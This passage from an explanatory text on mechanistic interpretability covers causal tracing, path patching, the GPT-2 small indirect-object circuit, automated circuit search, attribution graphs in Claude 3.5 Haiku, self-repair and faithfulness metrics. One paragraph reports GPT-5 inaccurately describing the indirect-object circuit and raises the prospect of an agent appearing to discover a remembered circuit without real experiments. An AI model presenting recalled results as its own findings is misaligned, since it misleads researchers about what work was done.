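*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) used a similar method, *causal tracing*, to look for where GPT-2 XL recalls facts. The researchers gave the model prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and added random noise to the starting vectors of the subject's name, so that the model would usually stop answering "Seattle". They then restored one clean hidden state at a time.

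Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single state, at the last token of the subject after layer 15, recovered 8.7 points. At that token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered 1.6. When Meng and colleagues restored a state from a low layer but held the later MLPs at that token at their noisy values, the benefit disappeared. Holding the attention blocks at their noisy values instead did not remove the benefit. Meng and colleagues proposed that MLPs in the middle layers look up facts about the subject, and that attention later copies the result to the end of the prompt.

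Heimersheim and Nanda report that a model can still produce the right answer when the noise is slightly weaker. They recommend using altered prompts instead, which also let a researcher choose exactly what changes.

### From components to connections

Patching a head changes the input of every later block, so a large effect on the output does not show which of those blocks responded. Head A might affect the output only through head B, or it might affect the output directly while B also uses A's output and adjusts the result.

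*Path patching* distinguishes the two by changing what one component receives from another. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, introduced the technique. To test the path from head A to head B, they:

1. ran the model on the original prompt and on an altered one, and saved all the values;
2. ran the original prompt again with A's output from the altered prompt, while holding every other head at its original output;
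3. recorded the input that B would receive in this run;
4. ran the original prompt a last time, replaced only B's input with the recorded one, and let everything after B respond normally.

Because the other heads stay fixed in step 2, A's influence can reach B only through the residual stream and the MLPs between them. The change in the final logits measures how much this connection matters. Researchers can also choose which of B's three inputs to replace. Changing B's queries or keys affects which positions it attends to, and changing its values affects what it copies from those positions.

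### The indirect-object circuit

Wang and colleagues used path patching to explain how GPT-2 small completes one type of sentence. An example is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary", the indirect object. GPT-2 small, released in 2019, is tiny by current standards, with 12 layers of 12 heads each, but what they found is still the standard example of a circuit in a language model.

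They generated sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. On average, the logit of the right name exceeded that of the wrong one by 3.56, and the model preferred the right name in 99.3% of the sentences. That percentage compares only the two names. Among all possible next words, the right name had an average probability of 49%, and *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), which returned to the task to study the model's mistakes, reports an accuracy of 79.7%. The circuit therefore explains how the model chooses between two names, not how it knows that a name should come next.

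A person could solve the task by listing the names, crossing out any that occurs twice and giving the one that remains. Wang and colleagues found 26 heads that together do something similar:

| Class | Heads | Works at | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token heads | 2 | The word after the first "John" | Copy information about "John" to the next word |
| Duplicate token heads | 3 | The second "John" | Signal that the name has occurred before, and where |
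| Induction heads | 4 | The second "John" | Give the same signal, using what the previous token heads wrote |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | The final "to" | Turn the name movers' attention away from "John" |
| Name mover heads | 3 | The final "to" | Attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
| Negative name mover heads | 2 | The final "to" | Lower the logit of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover heads | 8 | The final "to" | Take over if researchers remove the name movers |

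The researchers worked backward from the output. At each stage, they used path patching to find which heads mattered, used attention patterns to form hypotheses about what those heads were doing, and tested the hypotheses with further experiments.

Wang and colleagues replaced the direct path from each head to the logits and found three heads that strongly favoured the right name and two that worked against it. The three attended mostly to "Mary", with an average weight of 0.59, which suggested that they copy whatever name they attend to. To check this, Wang and colleagues took the residual stream at a name, multiplied it by a head's value and output matrices, and applied the unembedding, much as in the logit lens. The name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The two negative heads passed the same test with the sign reversed.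 Wang and colleagues speculate that these two heads help keep the model from being too confident when it is wrong.

This projection shows what a head would write if it attended to a given name, but it doesn't explain why the name movers attend to "Mary" and not "John". Wang and colleagues identified the four S-inhibition heads by patching the paths into the name movers' queries. When they patched all four at once, the name movers paid more attention to the first "John" and less to "Mary". The S-inhibition heads attended mostly to the second "John", so presumably they carried information about that name to the end of the sentence. That information could be the name itself or the position where it first occurred.

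To separate these, Wang and colleagues replaced the outputs of the S-inhibition heads with outputs from sentences in which the name, the position or both had changed. The table shows the logit difference, which is positive when the model prefers "Mary".

| | Original name | Random name | Names exchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original position | 3.55 | 2.45 | 1.77 |
| Positions exchanged | −0.99 | −1.96 | −3.16 |

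If $p$ is $+1$ for the original position and $-1$ for the exchanged one, and $n$ is $+1$, 0 or $-1$ for the three columns, the results are close to

$$2.31\,p + 0.99\,n$$

with an average error of 7% of the original logit difference. The model uses both kinds of information, but position matters more than twice as much. In the bottom right corner, the name movers attend to "John" and copy him instead, and the model prefers "John" almost as strongly as it used to prefer "Mary". This is much better evidence for their role than the attention pattern alone, because the experiment redirected their attention and the answer followed.

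The next step back led to heads at the second "John". Some attended to the first "John", and others to the word after it. The second pattern is typical of *induction heads*, which continue repeated sequences. After "A B ... A", they attend to B and make it more likely to come next. Wang and colleagues confirmed that the two main heads of this kind do this on repeated strings of random tokens. In the indirect-object task, however, later heads seem to use the induction heads' output as a pointer to the first "John".

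Wang and colleagues used patching again to test this role. Patching in outputs from sentences with the names in different positions lowered the logit difference by at least 88% as much as patching the S-inhibition heads did. Patching in outputs from sentences with different names in the same positions had less than 8% of that effect. They did not work out how the induction heads produce a pointer, and they skipped some checks on the duplicate token heads for lack of time.

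They then tested the circuit as a whole. They replaced the output of every head outside it, at each position, with that head's average over sentences with the same template but three different names, such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Anna gave a drink to". The average preserves information about the grammar but not about which name occurs twice. With only the circuit's heads working normally, the logit difference differed by 0.46 from the full model's 3.56, so the circuit's *faithfulness* is 87%.

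This figure does not cover the MLPs, which Wang and colleagues left running throughout. Removing every MLP after the first layer made the model unable to do the task, so they contribute something the circuit does not explain. High faithfulness also doesn't guarantee that a circuit includes every part that can do the job. Removing all three name movers lowered the logit difference by only 5%, because the backup heads took over.

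A probe at the final "to" might have recovered the position of the first "John" too. The circuit also identifies the heads that write this information, the heads that carry it to the end, and the queries that read it there, so researchers can predict what changing these parts will do. It also suggested a way to cause errors by changing only the prompt. If the model relies on detecting the repeated name, then repeating both names should cause mistakes. When Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", the model ranked the wrong name above the right one 23.4% of the time, compared with 0.4% when the inserted sentence mentioned John instead. They acknowledge that someone could have found these examples without the circuit.

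### Automating the search

Finding this circuit took a long series of experiments, each designed in response to the last. In 2023, Conmy and colleagues automated part of the work with an algorithm called ACDC. It treats the model as a graph whose nodes are heads and MLPs and whose edges are the connections between them. Starting at the output and working backward, ACDC replaces what each edge carries with the value from an altered prompt and measures how much the model's output changes, usually by KL divergence. If the change is below a chosen threshold, ACDC removes the edge permanently. Otherwise it restores the edge. The remaining edges form the circuit. A higher threshold gives a smaller circuit, and the order of removal can affect the result when two edges do the same job.

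ACDC has to run the model for every edge it tests. *Attribution patching*, which Nanda described in the same year, estimates the effect of a patch from a gradient instead. If $a$ is an internal value and $m$ is the metric, then

$$m_{\text{patched}} - m_{\text{altered}} \;\approx\; (a_{\text{clean}} - a_{\text{altered}}) \cdot \frac{\partial m}{\partial a}$$

where the derivative comes from the altered run. Two forward passes and one backward pass are enough to estimate all the patches.

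The estimate assumes that the metric changes linearly between the two values of $a$. Suppose a neuron stays off until $a$ exceeds 1, so that $m = 3\max(0, a - 1)$. If $a$ is 0 on the altered prompt and 2 on the clean one, the patch would raise $m$ from 0 to 3. But the derivative at 0 is 0, so attribution patching gives an estimate of 0. It is therefore better for choosing which patches to run than for replacing them.

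Neither algorithm shows what the parts it finds do. In the indirect-object work, researchers worked that out by looking at attention patterns and designing experiments. Researchers have begun to give this task to AI agents, but it is hard to tell how well they do it. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) includes GPT-5's description of the indirect-object circuit. GPT-5 describes the name movers correctly and refers to "canonical heads" from earlier work. But it wrongly describes the S-inhibition heads as lowering the logit of "John" directly, when they turn the name movers' attention away from that name. It also credits the earlier work to Anthropic, although Wang and colleagues were at Redwood Research and UC Berkeley. An agent that remembers a published circuit could appear to discover it without running a useful experiment.

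### Circuits made of learned features

Whole heads and neurons may also be the wrong units. Sharkey and colleagues point out that both tend to respond to several unrelated things, so a head's role in one task may not describe what it does elsewhere. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, built circuits from learned features instead. They trained an auxiliary network, a *cross-layer transcoder*, to reproduce the outputs of a model's MLPs:

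$$a^l = \mathrm{JumpReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}^l\, x^l\big), \qquad \hat{y}^l = \sum_{k \le l} W_{\text{dec}}^{k \to l}\, a^k$$

Here $x^l$ is the residual stream at layer $l$, $a^l$ contains the activations of that layer's features, and $\hat{y}^l$ is the reconstructed MLP output. JumpReLU sets an entry to zero unless it exceeds a threshold. Each feature reads from one layer but can write to all later ones. Training penalises both reconstruction errors and feature activity, so only about a hundred features are active at each token, out of up to 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku. People then label the features by reading texts that activate them.

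Replacing the MLPs with the transcoder gives a *replacement model*. For a small 18-layer model, the largest replacement model predicted the same next token as the original in 50% of cases, on a test that excluded very easy tokens. To study a single prompt more exactly, Ameisen and colleagues add back the remaining errors and hold the attention patterns and normalisation scales at the values the original model had on that prompt. The output then matches the original exactly, though the computation behind it might still differ.

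With those values fixed, each feature's input is a sum of contributions from earlier features, token embeddings and errors. An *attribution graph* shows these contributions as edges. The edge from feature $s$ to feature $t$ has the weight

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of $s$ and $w_{s \to t}$ is the strength of the connection. For example, suppose that a feature for Texas contributes 3 to a feature that promotes "Austin", and a feature for naming capitals contributes 2. If the threshold is 4, the "Austin" feature needs both. A full graph can have millions of edges, so Ameisen and colleagues remove the least influential parts. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and about 80% of the explained behaviour.

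Because the attention patterns are fixed, the graph shows what information moves between positions but not why it moves. On the indirect-object task, the graph could show "Mary" reaching the end of the sentence, but it would omit how S-inhibition heads work, since they act by changing where other heads attend.

### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey and colleagues computed an attribution graph for the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They grouped related features by hand and found two main routes to the answer. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, while features for the word "capital" activated features that promote the names of capitals. Both routes led to features that promote "Austin". The graph also contained a shortcut to the answer that bypassed the intermediate step of Texas.

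The graph describes the replacement model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested it by changing features in the original model. They suppressed one group at a time by setting its features to a negative multiple of their usual activation. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected those that promote capitals, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the "capital" features weakened those that promote capitals but left the Texas features largely unchanged. Suppressing the features that promote capitals made the model give an answer that was not a capital. These results support the existence of two separate routes, which the change from Austin to Sacramento alone could not have shown.

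The California features for that swap came from a prompt about Oakland. Similar swaps worked with places that are not U.S. states, but some needed a stronger intervention, perhaps because those features fit this circuit less naturally. These experiments don't settle whether the model looks up "Texas" and "capital" as a pair or merely adds a separate boost from each.

The effects on other features are also weaker evidence than they seem, because the method holds the layers within an intervention's range at fixed values, which guarantees some of the predicted effects there. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to changes in the model's output. They say the graphs gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that their published examples are successes.

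### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds

Attribution graphs can also help explain how a model gets from one number to another, a question the J-lens left open for 21 and 42. Ameisen and colleagues studied "36+59=" in Claude 3.5 Haiku. One group of features used only the last digits, 6 and 9, to indicate that the sum ends in 5. Other features used approximate sizes to indicate a sum of around 92. Together they led to 95, without the column-by-column carrying taught in school.

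The intermediate features that combine a 6 and a 9 exist for a mathematical reason. Before the threshold, a feature's input is a sum of one term for each number, so

$$f(1,4) + f(2,3) = f(1,3) + f(2,4)$$

Assuming a threshold of zero, a feature that responds to both $1+4$ and $2+3$ must therefore also respond to $1+3$ or $2+4$. So no feature could detect exactly the pairs that add up to 5 in a single step. The model first has to detect narrower combinations and then pool them.

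Suppressing the features for the final 6 disrupted the last digit but left the features for approximate size mostly intact. The model answered 98, as we would expect if it had added 9 to 9 in the last column and kept the original tens digit. By the same reasoning, suppressing the 9 should have given 92, but the model answered 91.

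## How far can a circuit explanation be trusted?

When an explanation predicts the wrong answer, such as 92 when the model answered 91, researchers know that the explanation is missing something. Other results are harder to interpret. A model may give the same answer after researchers remove a head it normally uses, or an intervention may produce the expected answer through a mechanism the model never uses on its own.

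### When removing a head changes nothing

Suppose the logit for "Austin" is the larger of two heads' outputs, $\max(a, b)$, and both heads output 3. Removing either leaves the logit at 3, but removing both lowers it to 0. A researcher who removes one head at a time will conclude that neither matters, although both carry the answer. Something similar happened in GPT-2 small, where backup heads took over after Wang and colleagues removed the name movers.

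In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues looked for this behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family. On 1,209 factual prompts, they compared two measures of a layer's importance. The direct effect is how much the layer's own output adds to the logit of the model's top answer. The total effect is how much that logit changes when they replace the layer's output with its output on another prompt. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although we would expect it to be at least as large because later layers lose an input too.

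Later layers were compensating. When the researchers removed attention layer 18 on one prompt, attention layer 20 contributed more, and late MLPs, which often lower the logit of the top answer, lowered it less. In the middle of the network, these responses restored about 70% of the lost logit. At layer 23 of 32, a linear fit between the layer's direct effect and the compensation for it accounted for 92% of the variance.

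An ablation with no effect can mean two quite different things. Let $y = x + f$, where $x$ is the part that a researcher removes and $f$ is what later parts add, and suppose that $x$ is normally 3:

| | Intact model | With $x$ removed |
|---|---|---|
| Later parts always cancel $x$ | 3 − 3 = 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 |
| Later parts replace $x$ if it is missing | 3 + 0 = 3 | 0 + 3 = 3 |

Ablating $x$ leaves the output unchanged whether later parts were cancelling its effect or other parts replace it, but $x$ produces the answer only if later parts do not cancel it. McGrath and colleagues distinguished cancelling from replacing by recording every layer's direct effect before and after the ablation, and found some of each in the Chinchilla model.

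Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, studied the effect of removing single heads while models processed ordinary text, including a million tokens for the model Pythia-1B. If a head contributes 0.5 to the logit of the correct token, and removing the head lowers that logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. They found self-repair for many later heads across several model families. It was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token, and sometimes the model did better without the head.

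Part of the effect comes from the final normalisation. Suppose that the correct token's logit is 10, that a head contributes 0.5 of it, and that no later head or MLP reacts to the head's removal. Removing the head usually shortens the final state, so normalisation divides by a smaller number. If this enlarges everything that remains by 2%, the new logit is

$$(10 - 0.5) \times 1.02 = 9.69$$

and the loss is 0.31 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda attribute perhaps 30% of self-repair to this rescaling, though they treat the figure as a rough indication. For one head in Pythia-160M, they checked the 2% of tokens on which it had the largest direct effect. Replacing the head's output with zeros enlarged the remaining logits on all of those tokens, and replacing it with a resampled value did so on 91%.

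Wang and colleagues guessed that backup heads exist because GPT-2 was trained with dropout, but the Chinchilla model was trained without it. Rushing and Nanda suggest that several heads may respond to the same signal that a task still needs doing, and whichever comes first does the task and removes the signal. When they gave the backup heads the state that the name movers normally read, the backup heads copied names too. On general text, the backup heads sometimes do this without any intervention, so "backup" may describe their role in one type of sentence better than their role in the model as a whole. The explanation does not cover every head, since induction heads and heads that attend to the previous token do not seem to have replacements.

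Redundancy makes ablation a poor measure of how much a head matters, but circuits can still be found. Rushing and Nanda point out that a few components matter far more than the rest, so most of them still stand out when the model partly compensates for their removal. Borderline components are more likely to be wrongly included or excluded by a threshold.

Researchers can also combine tests that fail in different cases. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) uses both directions of patching to sort connections into AND, OR and ADDER gates. The two directions give different results for an AND or an OR gate. For an ADDER gate with two equal heads, patching one head in either direction has half the full effect.

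A further test comes from Wang and colleagues. *An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives it as

$$\big|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)\big|$$

where $F$ is the task score, $M$ is the full model, $C$ is the circuit and $K$ is any set of parts within the circuit. The researcher removes $K$ from both and compares what is left. In the example with $\max(a, b)$, a circuit that contains only the first head matches the model perfectly at first. After removal of that head, the circuit scores 0 and the model still scores 3, which reveals that the circuit was incomplete. A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million such subsets, so in practice researchers can check only some of them.

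### Is the faithfulness score a property of the circuit?

The indirect-object circuit had a faithfulness of 87%. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, measured its faithfulness again with small changes to the method, and some versions gave scores above 100% or below 0%. A score above 100% means the circuit prefers the right name more strongly than the full model does, and a score below 0% means it prefers the wrong name.

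| Change to the method | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Ablate connections instead of whole heads | Much higher |
| Replace values with resampled ones instead of averages | Lower |
| Ablate at every position, ignoring the positions in the circuit | Lower |
| Compute the averages from more sentences | Higher |
| Calculate a percentage for each sentence, then average | Much higher |

The change from whole heads to connections is the most worrying because Wang and colleagues described their circuit in terms of connections. Testing those connections at the specified positions gave a median well over 100%.

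The last row concerns only arithmetic. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two sentences are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives $2.5/2.5 = 100\%$. Averaging the percentages for each sentence gives $(75\% + 200\%)/2 = 137.5\%$. You can't tell from either result that the circuit was wrong on both sentences. In the real data, some sentences had scores in the tens of thousands of percent, presumably because the full model's logit difference was close to zero. Miller and colleagues recommend reporting the worst cases as well as the average.

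Some of the disagreement arises because different ablations measure different things. Miller and colleagues studied a tiny transformer that was compiled from a known program rather than trained. The program calculates what proportion of the characters so far are "x". One connection carries only the positions of the tokens, which are the same for every input of a given length. Setting this connection to zero removes the positions and breaks the program, but replacing its value with the value from another input of the same length changes nothing. The connection therefore counts as part of the circuit when it is tested by zeroing, but not when it is tested by replacement.

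This affected an evaluation of three automatic search methods. Conmy and colleagues had compared the methods' results with the circuit needed under zero ablation, although all three methods searched by resampling or an approximation to it. None recovered the circuit fully. When Miller and colleagues adapted the methods to test connections and compared their results with the circuit needed under resampling, all three recovered it perfectly.

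For the indirect-object task, zero ablation is suited to studying both how GPT-2 decides that a name should come next and how it picks the right one, while mean ablation is suited to studying only the second step. Different scores from the two methods need not conflict if each is reported with its ablation and the question it addresses. Differences caused by the order of averaging or the number of sentences can't be justified this way, because they don't reflect different questions about the model.

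Trying several ablations helps show whether a conclusion depends on one of them. Like a probe, a circuit selected for its high score also needs testing on prompts that weren't used to select it.

### Interventions that create unnatural states

A patch usually combines values from two runs, and the result may be a state that no input produces. Suppose a model's natural states fill a disc of radius 1. The states $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ both lie on its edge. Replacing the second entry of $(1, 0)$ with that of $(0, 1)$ gives $(1, 1)$, which is 1.41 from the centre and outside the disc. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show that patching individual entries can produce a state outside the natural region unless that region is a box aligned with the axes.

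Grant and colleagues also measured this problem in language models. Adding the average difference between two classes, replacing a state with a reconstruction from learned features, and swapping values along trained directions all moved states away from their natural distribution. Larger interventions are a concern, and Grant and colleagues note that Lindsey and colleagues multiplied some feature values by up to 15.

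Leaving the natural region is not always a problem. If every later matrix maps the added part to zero, the rest of the computation is unaffected. The danger is that an edit activates something that is normally silent. In one of Grant and colleagues' examples, a state has four entries and feeds three units, each of which outputs zero if its input is negative:

$$u_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(0.75x_1 + 0.25x_2 + 0.5x_4 - 0.5)$$
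$$u_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - 0.5), \qquad u_3 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - x_3 - x_4)$$

The network answers "A" if the three outputs add up to more than zero, and "B" otherwise. There are two natural states for each answer. A researcher takes the average A state, subtracts the average B state, and adds the result, $(0.5, 0.5, 0, -0.5)$, to each B state:

| State | $u_1$ | $u_2$ | $u_3$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
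| A, $(1,0,1,0)$ | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A, $(0,1,1,0)$ | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B, $(0,0,1,0)$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, $(0,0,1,1)$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Edited B, $(0.5,0.5,1,-0.5)$ | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Edited B, $(0.5,0.5,1,0.5)$ | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Both edits change the answer to "A", but one of them works only through $u_3$, which is zero for every natural state. The experiment looks like a complete success even though that edit relies on a mechanism the network never uses on its own.

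The unusual activity may also have effects that appear only in another context. Grant and colleagues extend the example with a third answer, "C", whose score depends partly on $u_3$ and partly on a context value. When the context value is 0.8, the state edited to give "A" gives "C" instead, although no natural state would give "C". Testing an intervention in one context can miss such an effect, and nobody can test every context.

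As a partial remedy, Grant and colleagues penalise trained interventions for moving away from natural states that have the intended values. In a 7-billion-parameter model, a small penalty kept the edited states closer to natural ones without reducing the interventions' accuracy. In small artificial tasks, a modified version of the penalty also made interventions work better on cases outside their training data. But an edit that is small or close to natural states may still use hidden routes, and there is still no general way to identify the harmful cases. Grant and colleagues recommend reporting how far edited states depart from natural ones and testing interventions in different contexts.

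A more independent check is to use the circuit to predict what the unedited model will do on a new kind of prompt. Wang and colleagues predicted that GPT-2 would choose the wrong name if an added sentence repeated the right one, and it began to do so. They changed only the text, so the errors could not have come from an unnatural internal state. The check is weaker in another respect, because a different circuit might predict the same errors.

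### Many circuits for the same behaviour

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied how often different explanations pass the same tests, using networks small enough to check every possibility. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. They tested every subnetwork on its own and found 85 that got every answer right.

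They then looked for ways to describe the neurons in each subnetwork as logic gates. Suppose a neuron's value is 0 when both inputs are 0, 1 when only one of them is 1, and 2 when both are. The same neuron computes OR if we count values above 0.5 as "on", and AND if we set the limit at 1.5. Allowing such choices throughout each of the 85 subnetworks gave an average of 535.8 consistent descriptions per subnetwork, or 45,543 in total.

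Interventions still left more than one possible explanation. Méloux and colleagues also started from two algorithms for XOR and searched the network for groups of neurons that could represent each algorithm's variables. They required that swapping the neurons' values always have the same effect as swapping the variables. They found 159 matches, including perfect ones for both algorithms.

Larger networks had more explanations. Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of circuit descriptions from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect matches between algorithms and neurons from 8 to 3,700. The searches considered only the smaller subnetworks, so the number of descriptions is a lower bound. Training one network to compute several gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but the reduction levelled off after four gates. In a bigger network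 that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

Several explanations of the same network may work, and Méloux and colleagues think how much this matters depends on what the explanation is for. Someone who wants to predict or control the network may not mind, but someone who wants to know how it actually computes its answer needs stricter criteria. In their experiments, choosing the smallest circuit still left more than one candidate. They suggest requiring an explanation to account for the parts it leaves out, and testing it against several criteria. They leave open whether a unique explanation is achievable. They compare this to two formulations of classical mechanics that make the same predictions but posit different underlying entities.

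XOR is unusually permissive because it has only four possible inputs before noise is added. A language task has far more inputs on which two explanations might disagree. Still, Méloux and colleagues are right that we can't assume the problem disappears with size.

*Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) offers some evidence from language models. It studies the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small and five models with the same architecture that differ from one another only in random seed. All six models are 98.9% to 99.8% accurate. For each model, the paper tested all 16,384 subsets of the 14 most influential heads to find the smallest set that was sufficient by its measure. GPT-2 small needed three heads, while the other five models needed two each. Among all 144 heads, each of those five models had exactly one sufficient pair, and GPT-2 small had none.

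A strict enough criterion can pick out a single smallest set of heads in one model. That set may not be the whole mechanism, and its heads may have more than one possible interpretation. The result also shows that a circuit from one model may not describe another model that does the task equally well.

### Finding a fact and editing it

Causal tracing pointed to MLPs in the middle layers of GPT-2 XL as where the model recalls facts, such as the location of the Space Needle. Meng and colleagues then changed facts by rewriting an MLP's weights in that region. But Hase and colleagues (2023) found that causal tracing did not predict where editing a fact works best, so a successful edit does not confirm that the fact was stored there.

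Editing a component can change the model's answer even if that component played no part in the original answer, because the edit may add something new without changing the mechanism that produced the original. Suppose that one MLP adds 3 to the logit of "Seattle", and a later MLP adds nothing to the logit of any city. If a researcher changes the later MLP so that it adds 5 to the logit of "Portland" whenever the prompt mentions the Space Needle, the model will answer "Portland".

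Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, studied a case in which edits seemed to give strong evidence that a particular location encoded a behaviour. They adapted methods for training a whole language model to behave in a desired way so that they could find the best possible edit at a given location. The best edits at randomly chosen locations could work as well as training the full model. Wang and Veitch conclude that a successful local edit is little or no evidence that the location encodes the behaviour.

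These results show that a successful edit does not tell us where the model stores something, and they weaken the case for using causal tracing to choose where to edit. They do not refute the original observation that restoring certain states brings back the right answer. That observation concerns the route information takes on a particular prompt, and the easiest place to insert a different fact need not be on that route.

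These objections also apply less strongly to ordinary activation patching than to optimised edits. A researcher who optimises an edit can write almost anything into a location. In activation patching, the inserted value comes from the model's own processing of another prompt, so its effect provides some evidence about what that value carries. The value can still combine unnaturally with the model's other activations, and redundancy can still hide other places that carry the same information.

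### What attribution graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that they found attribution graphs satisfying for a quarter of the prompts they tried. Since they chose the prompts and judged the graphs themselves, this figure doesn't measure the share of a model's behaviour that the method explains. The successful examples may also involve simpler computations than the failures. A clear graph for the Dallas prompt is evidence of how the model handled that prompt, but it gives little reason to expect an equally clear graph for another.

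Even a satisfying graph contains parts that nobody has explained. Ameisen and colleagues add back the transcoder's errors on each prompt, so the corrected replacement model matches the original exactly. It would match even if the transcoder's features were always zero, because the errors would supply everything the features missed. The match is therefore no evidence of how good the explanation is.

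How far a circuit explanation can be trusted depends on how much the errors contribute to the answer. The graph shows them as separate nodes connected to later features and to the output. If labelled features add 6 to the logit of "Austin" and error nodes add 2, a quarter of the total contribution is unexplained. Even if the errors contribute little in total, they could contain the step that a researcher wants to understand.

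Interventions on the original model are a better test because its real MLPs do the later computation. *circuit-tracer*, a software package for building these graphs, lets other researchers set features to chosen values and check whether the output changes as the graph predicts. Barez and colleagues report that recent work has called for falsifiable and reproducible claims in interpretability research, and these tests partly meet that demand. They can confirm that a labelled feature matters, but they don't identify what the errors represent.

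### Which claims about the indirect-object circuit survive?

The best-supported claim is that the S-inhibition heads use the position of the repeated name to turn the name movers' attention away from it. Wang and colleagues redirected that attention by substituting values from other sentences, and the model's answer changed accordingly. This is good evidence even if the circuit omits other heads that can do the same job.

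The claim that the circuit reproduces 87% of GPT-2 small's preference for the right name also holds, but only as an average over sentences, with the other heads replaced by averaged values and all the MLPs left running. This doesn't show that GPT-2 small performs the task with these 26 heads alone. The evidence that language models in general perform the task this way is even weaker, since models trained differently from GPT-2 small can reach nearly perfect accuracy with a different set of heads.

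## What would show that a network runs a particular algorithm?

Wang and colleagues first found the heads that mattered for the indirect-object task and then worked out what those heads did. A researcher can also write down an algorithm first and then search the network for its variables, an order Méloux and colleagues call "what-then-where". The usual standard of success is *causal abstraction*, which requires interventions on the algorithm and on the network to have matching results. Geiger and colleagues applied this standard to neural networks in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021).

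### Swapping a partial sum

To test for causal abstraction, a researcher needs an algorithm, a map that assigns each of its variables to a part of the network, and a set of interventions under which the algorithm and the network must agree. Suppose a network adds three numbers, $a$, $b$ and $c$, and she thinks that it first computes $S = a + b$ and then $S + c$, with a certain group of neurons holding $S$. She runs the network on a *base* input and on a *source* input, and copies the values of those neurons from the source run into the base run. This *interchange intervention* is the same operation as activation patching, except that the algorithm predicts exactly what the output should be.

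| | $S$ | $c$ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base, (1, 2, 3) | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Source, (4, 5, 6) | 9 | 6 | 15 |
| Base with $S$ from the source | 9 | 3 | 12 |

If the network ignored these neurons, the output would stay at 6. If they held the final answer, it would be 15.

An output of 12 does not show that the neurons hold $a + b$. Every number in this source is three more than its counterpart in the base, so replacing the sum of any two inputs adds six. Swapping neurons that held $b + c$ would also give $1 + 11 = 12$. A source of (4, 6, 9) would distinguish the sums, because the output would be 13 for $a + b$, 16 for $b + c$ and 15 for $a + c$. Even an output of 13 leaves open whether the neurons hold the sum or hold $a$ and $b$ separately, to be added later. To find out, she could look for a smaller group of neurons that carries $a$ alone, so that swapping it gives $4 + 2 + 3 = 9$.

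One pair of inputs is therefore never enough. *Interchange intervention accuracy*, or IIA, is the share of pairs in a test set $D$ for which the network and the algorithm give the same output after the swap:

$$\mathrm{IIA} = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{(x,\,x') \in D} \mathbf{1}\big[N_{x \leftarrow x'} = A_{x \leftarrow x'}\big]$$

Here $x$ is the base, $x'$ is the source, and $N_{x \leftarrow x'}$ and $A_{x \leftarrow x'}$ are the outputs of the network and the algorithm after the swap. The later theory paper, *Causal Abstraction* (2023), uses IIA to measure how closely an algorithm approximates a network when the match is imperfect. A network that answers every ordinary input correctly can still have a low IIA if it reaches its answers in some other way or if the researcher has matched the algorithm's variables to the wrong parts of the network.

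*Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) uses the test as a training method. It trains the network until swapping activations between inputs has the effects expected from the algorithm, rather than searching a finished network for an algorithm.

IIA compares only outputs, not the steps an algorithm takes to reach them, as Muratore and Mathis (2026) point out in *Programmable Semantic Interventions*. In the Dallas example, looking up a state's capital and adding separate boosts for the state and for capitals both predict "Sacramento" after a swap to California, so both explanations get the same score. Muratore and Mathis therefore developed a method that doesn't require the researcher to specify an algorithm. The researcher states only which answers are possible and how a swap should change them, and the method finds variables about as well as one that needs the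 whole algorithm. A high IIA is thus good evidence about a variable but weaker evidence about the procedure that uses it.

### Learning where to swap

A variable may not have any neurons of its own. Suppose that two neurons store $S$ and $c$ together as

$$h = S\,(1, 2) + c\,(2, -1)$$

and that later layers compute $(3h_1 + h_2)/5$, which equals $S + c$. The base (1, 2, 3) gives the state $(9, 3)$, and the source (4, 5, 6) gives $(21, 12)$. Swapping the first neuron produces an output of 13.2, and swapping the second produces 7.8. But if we swap the component along the direction $(1, 2)$, the state becomes $(15, 15)$ and the output is 12, as the algorithm predicts.

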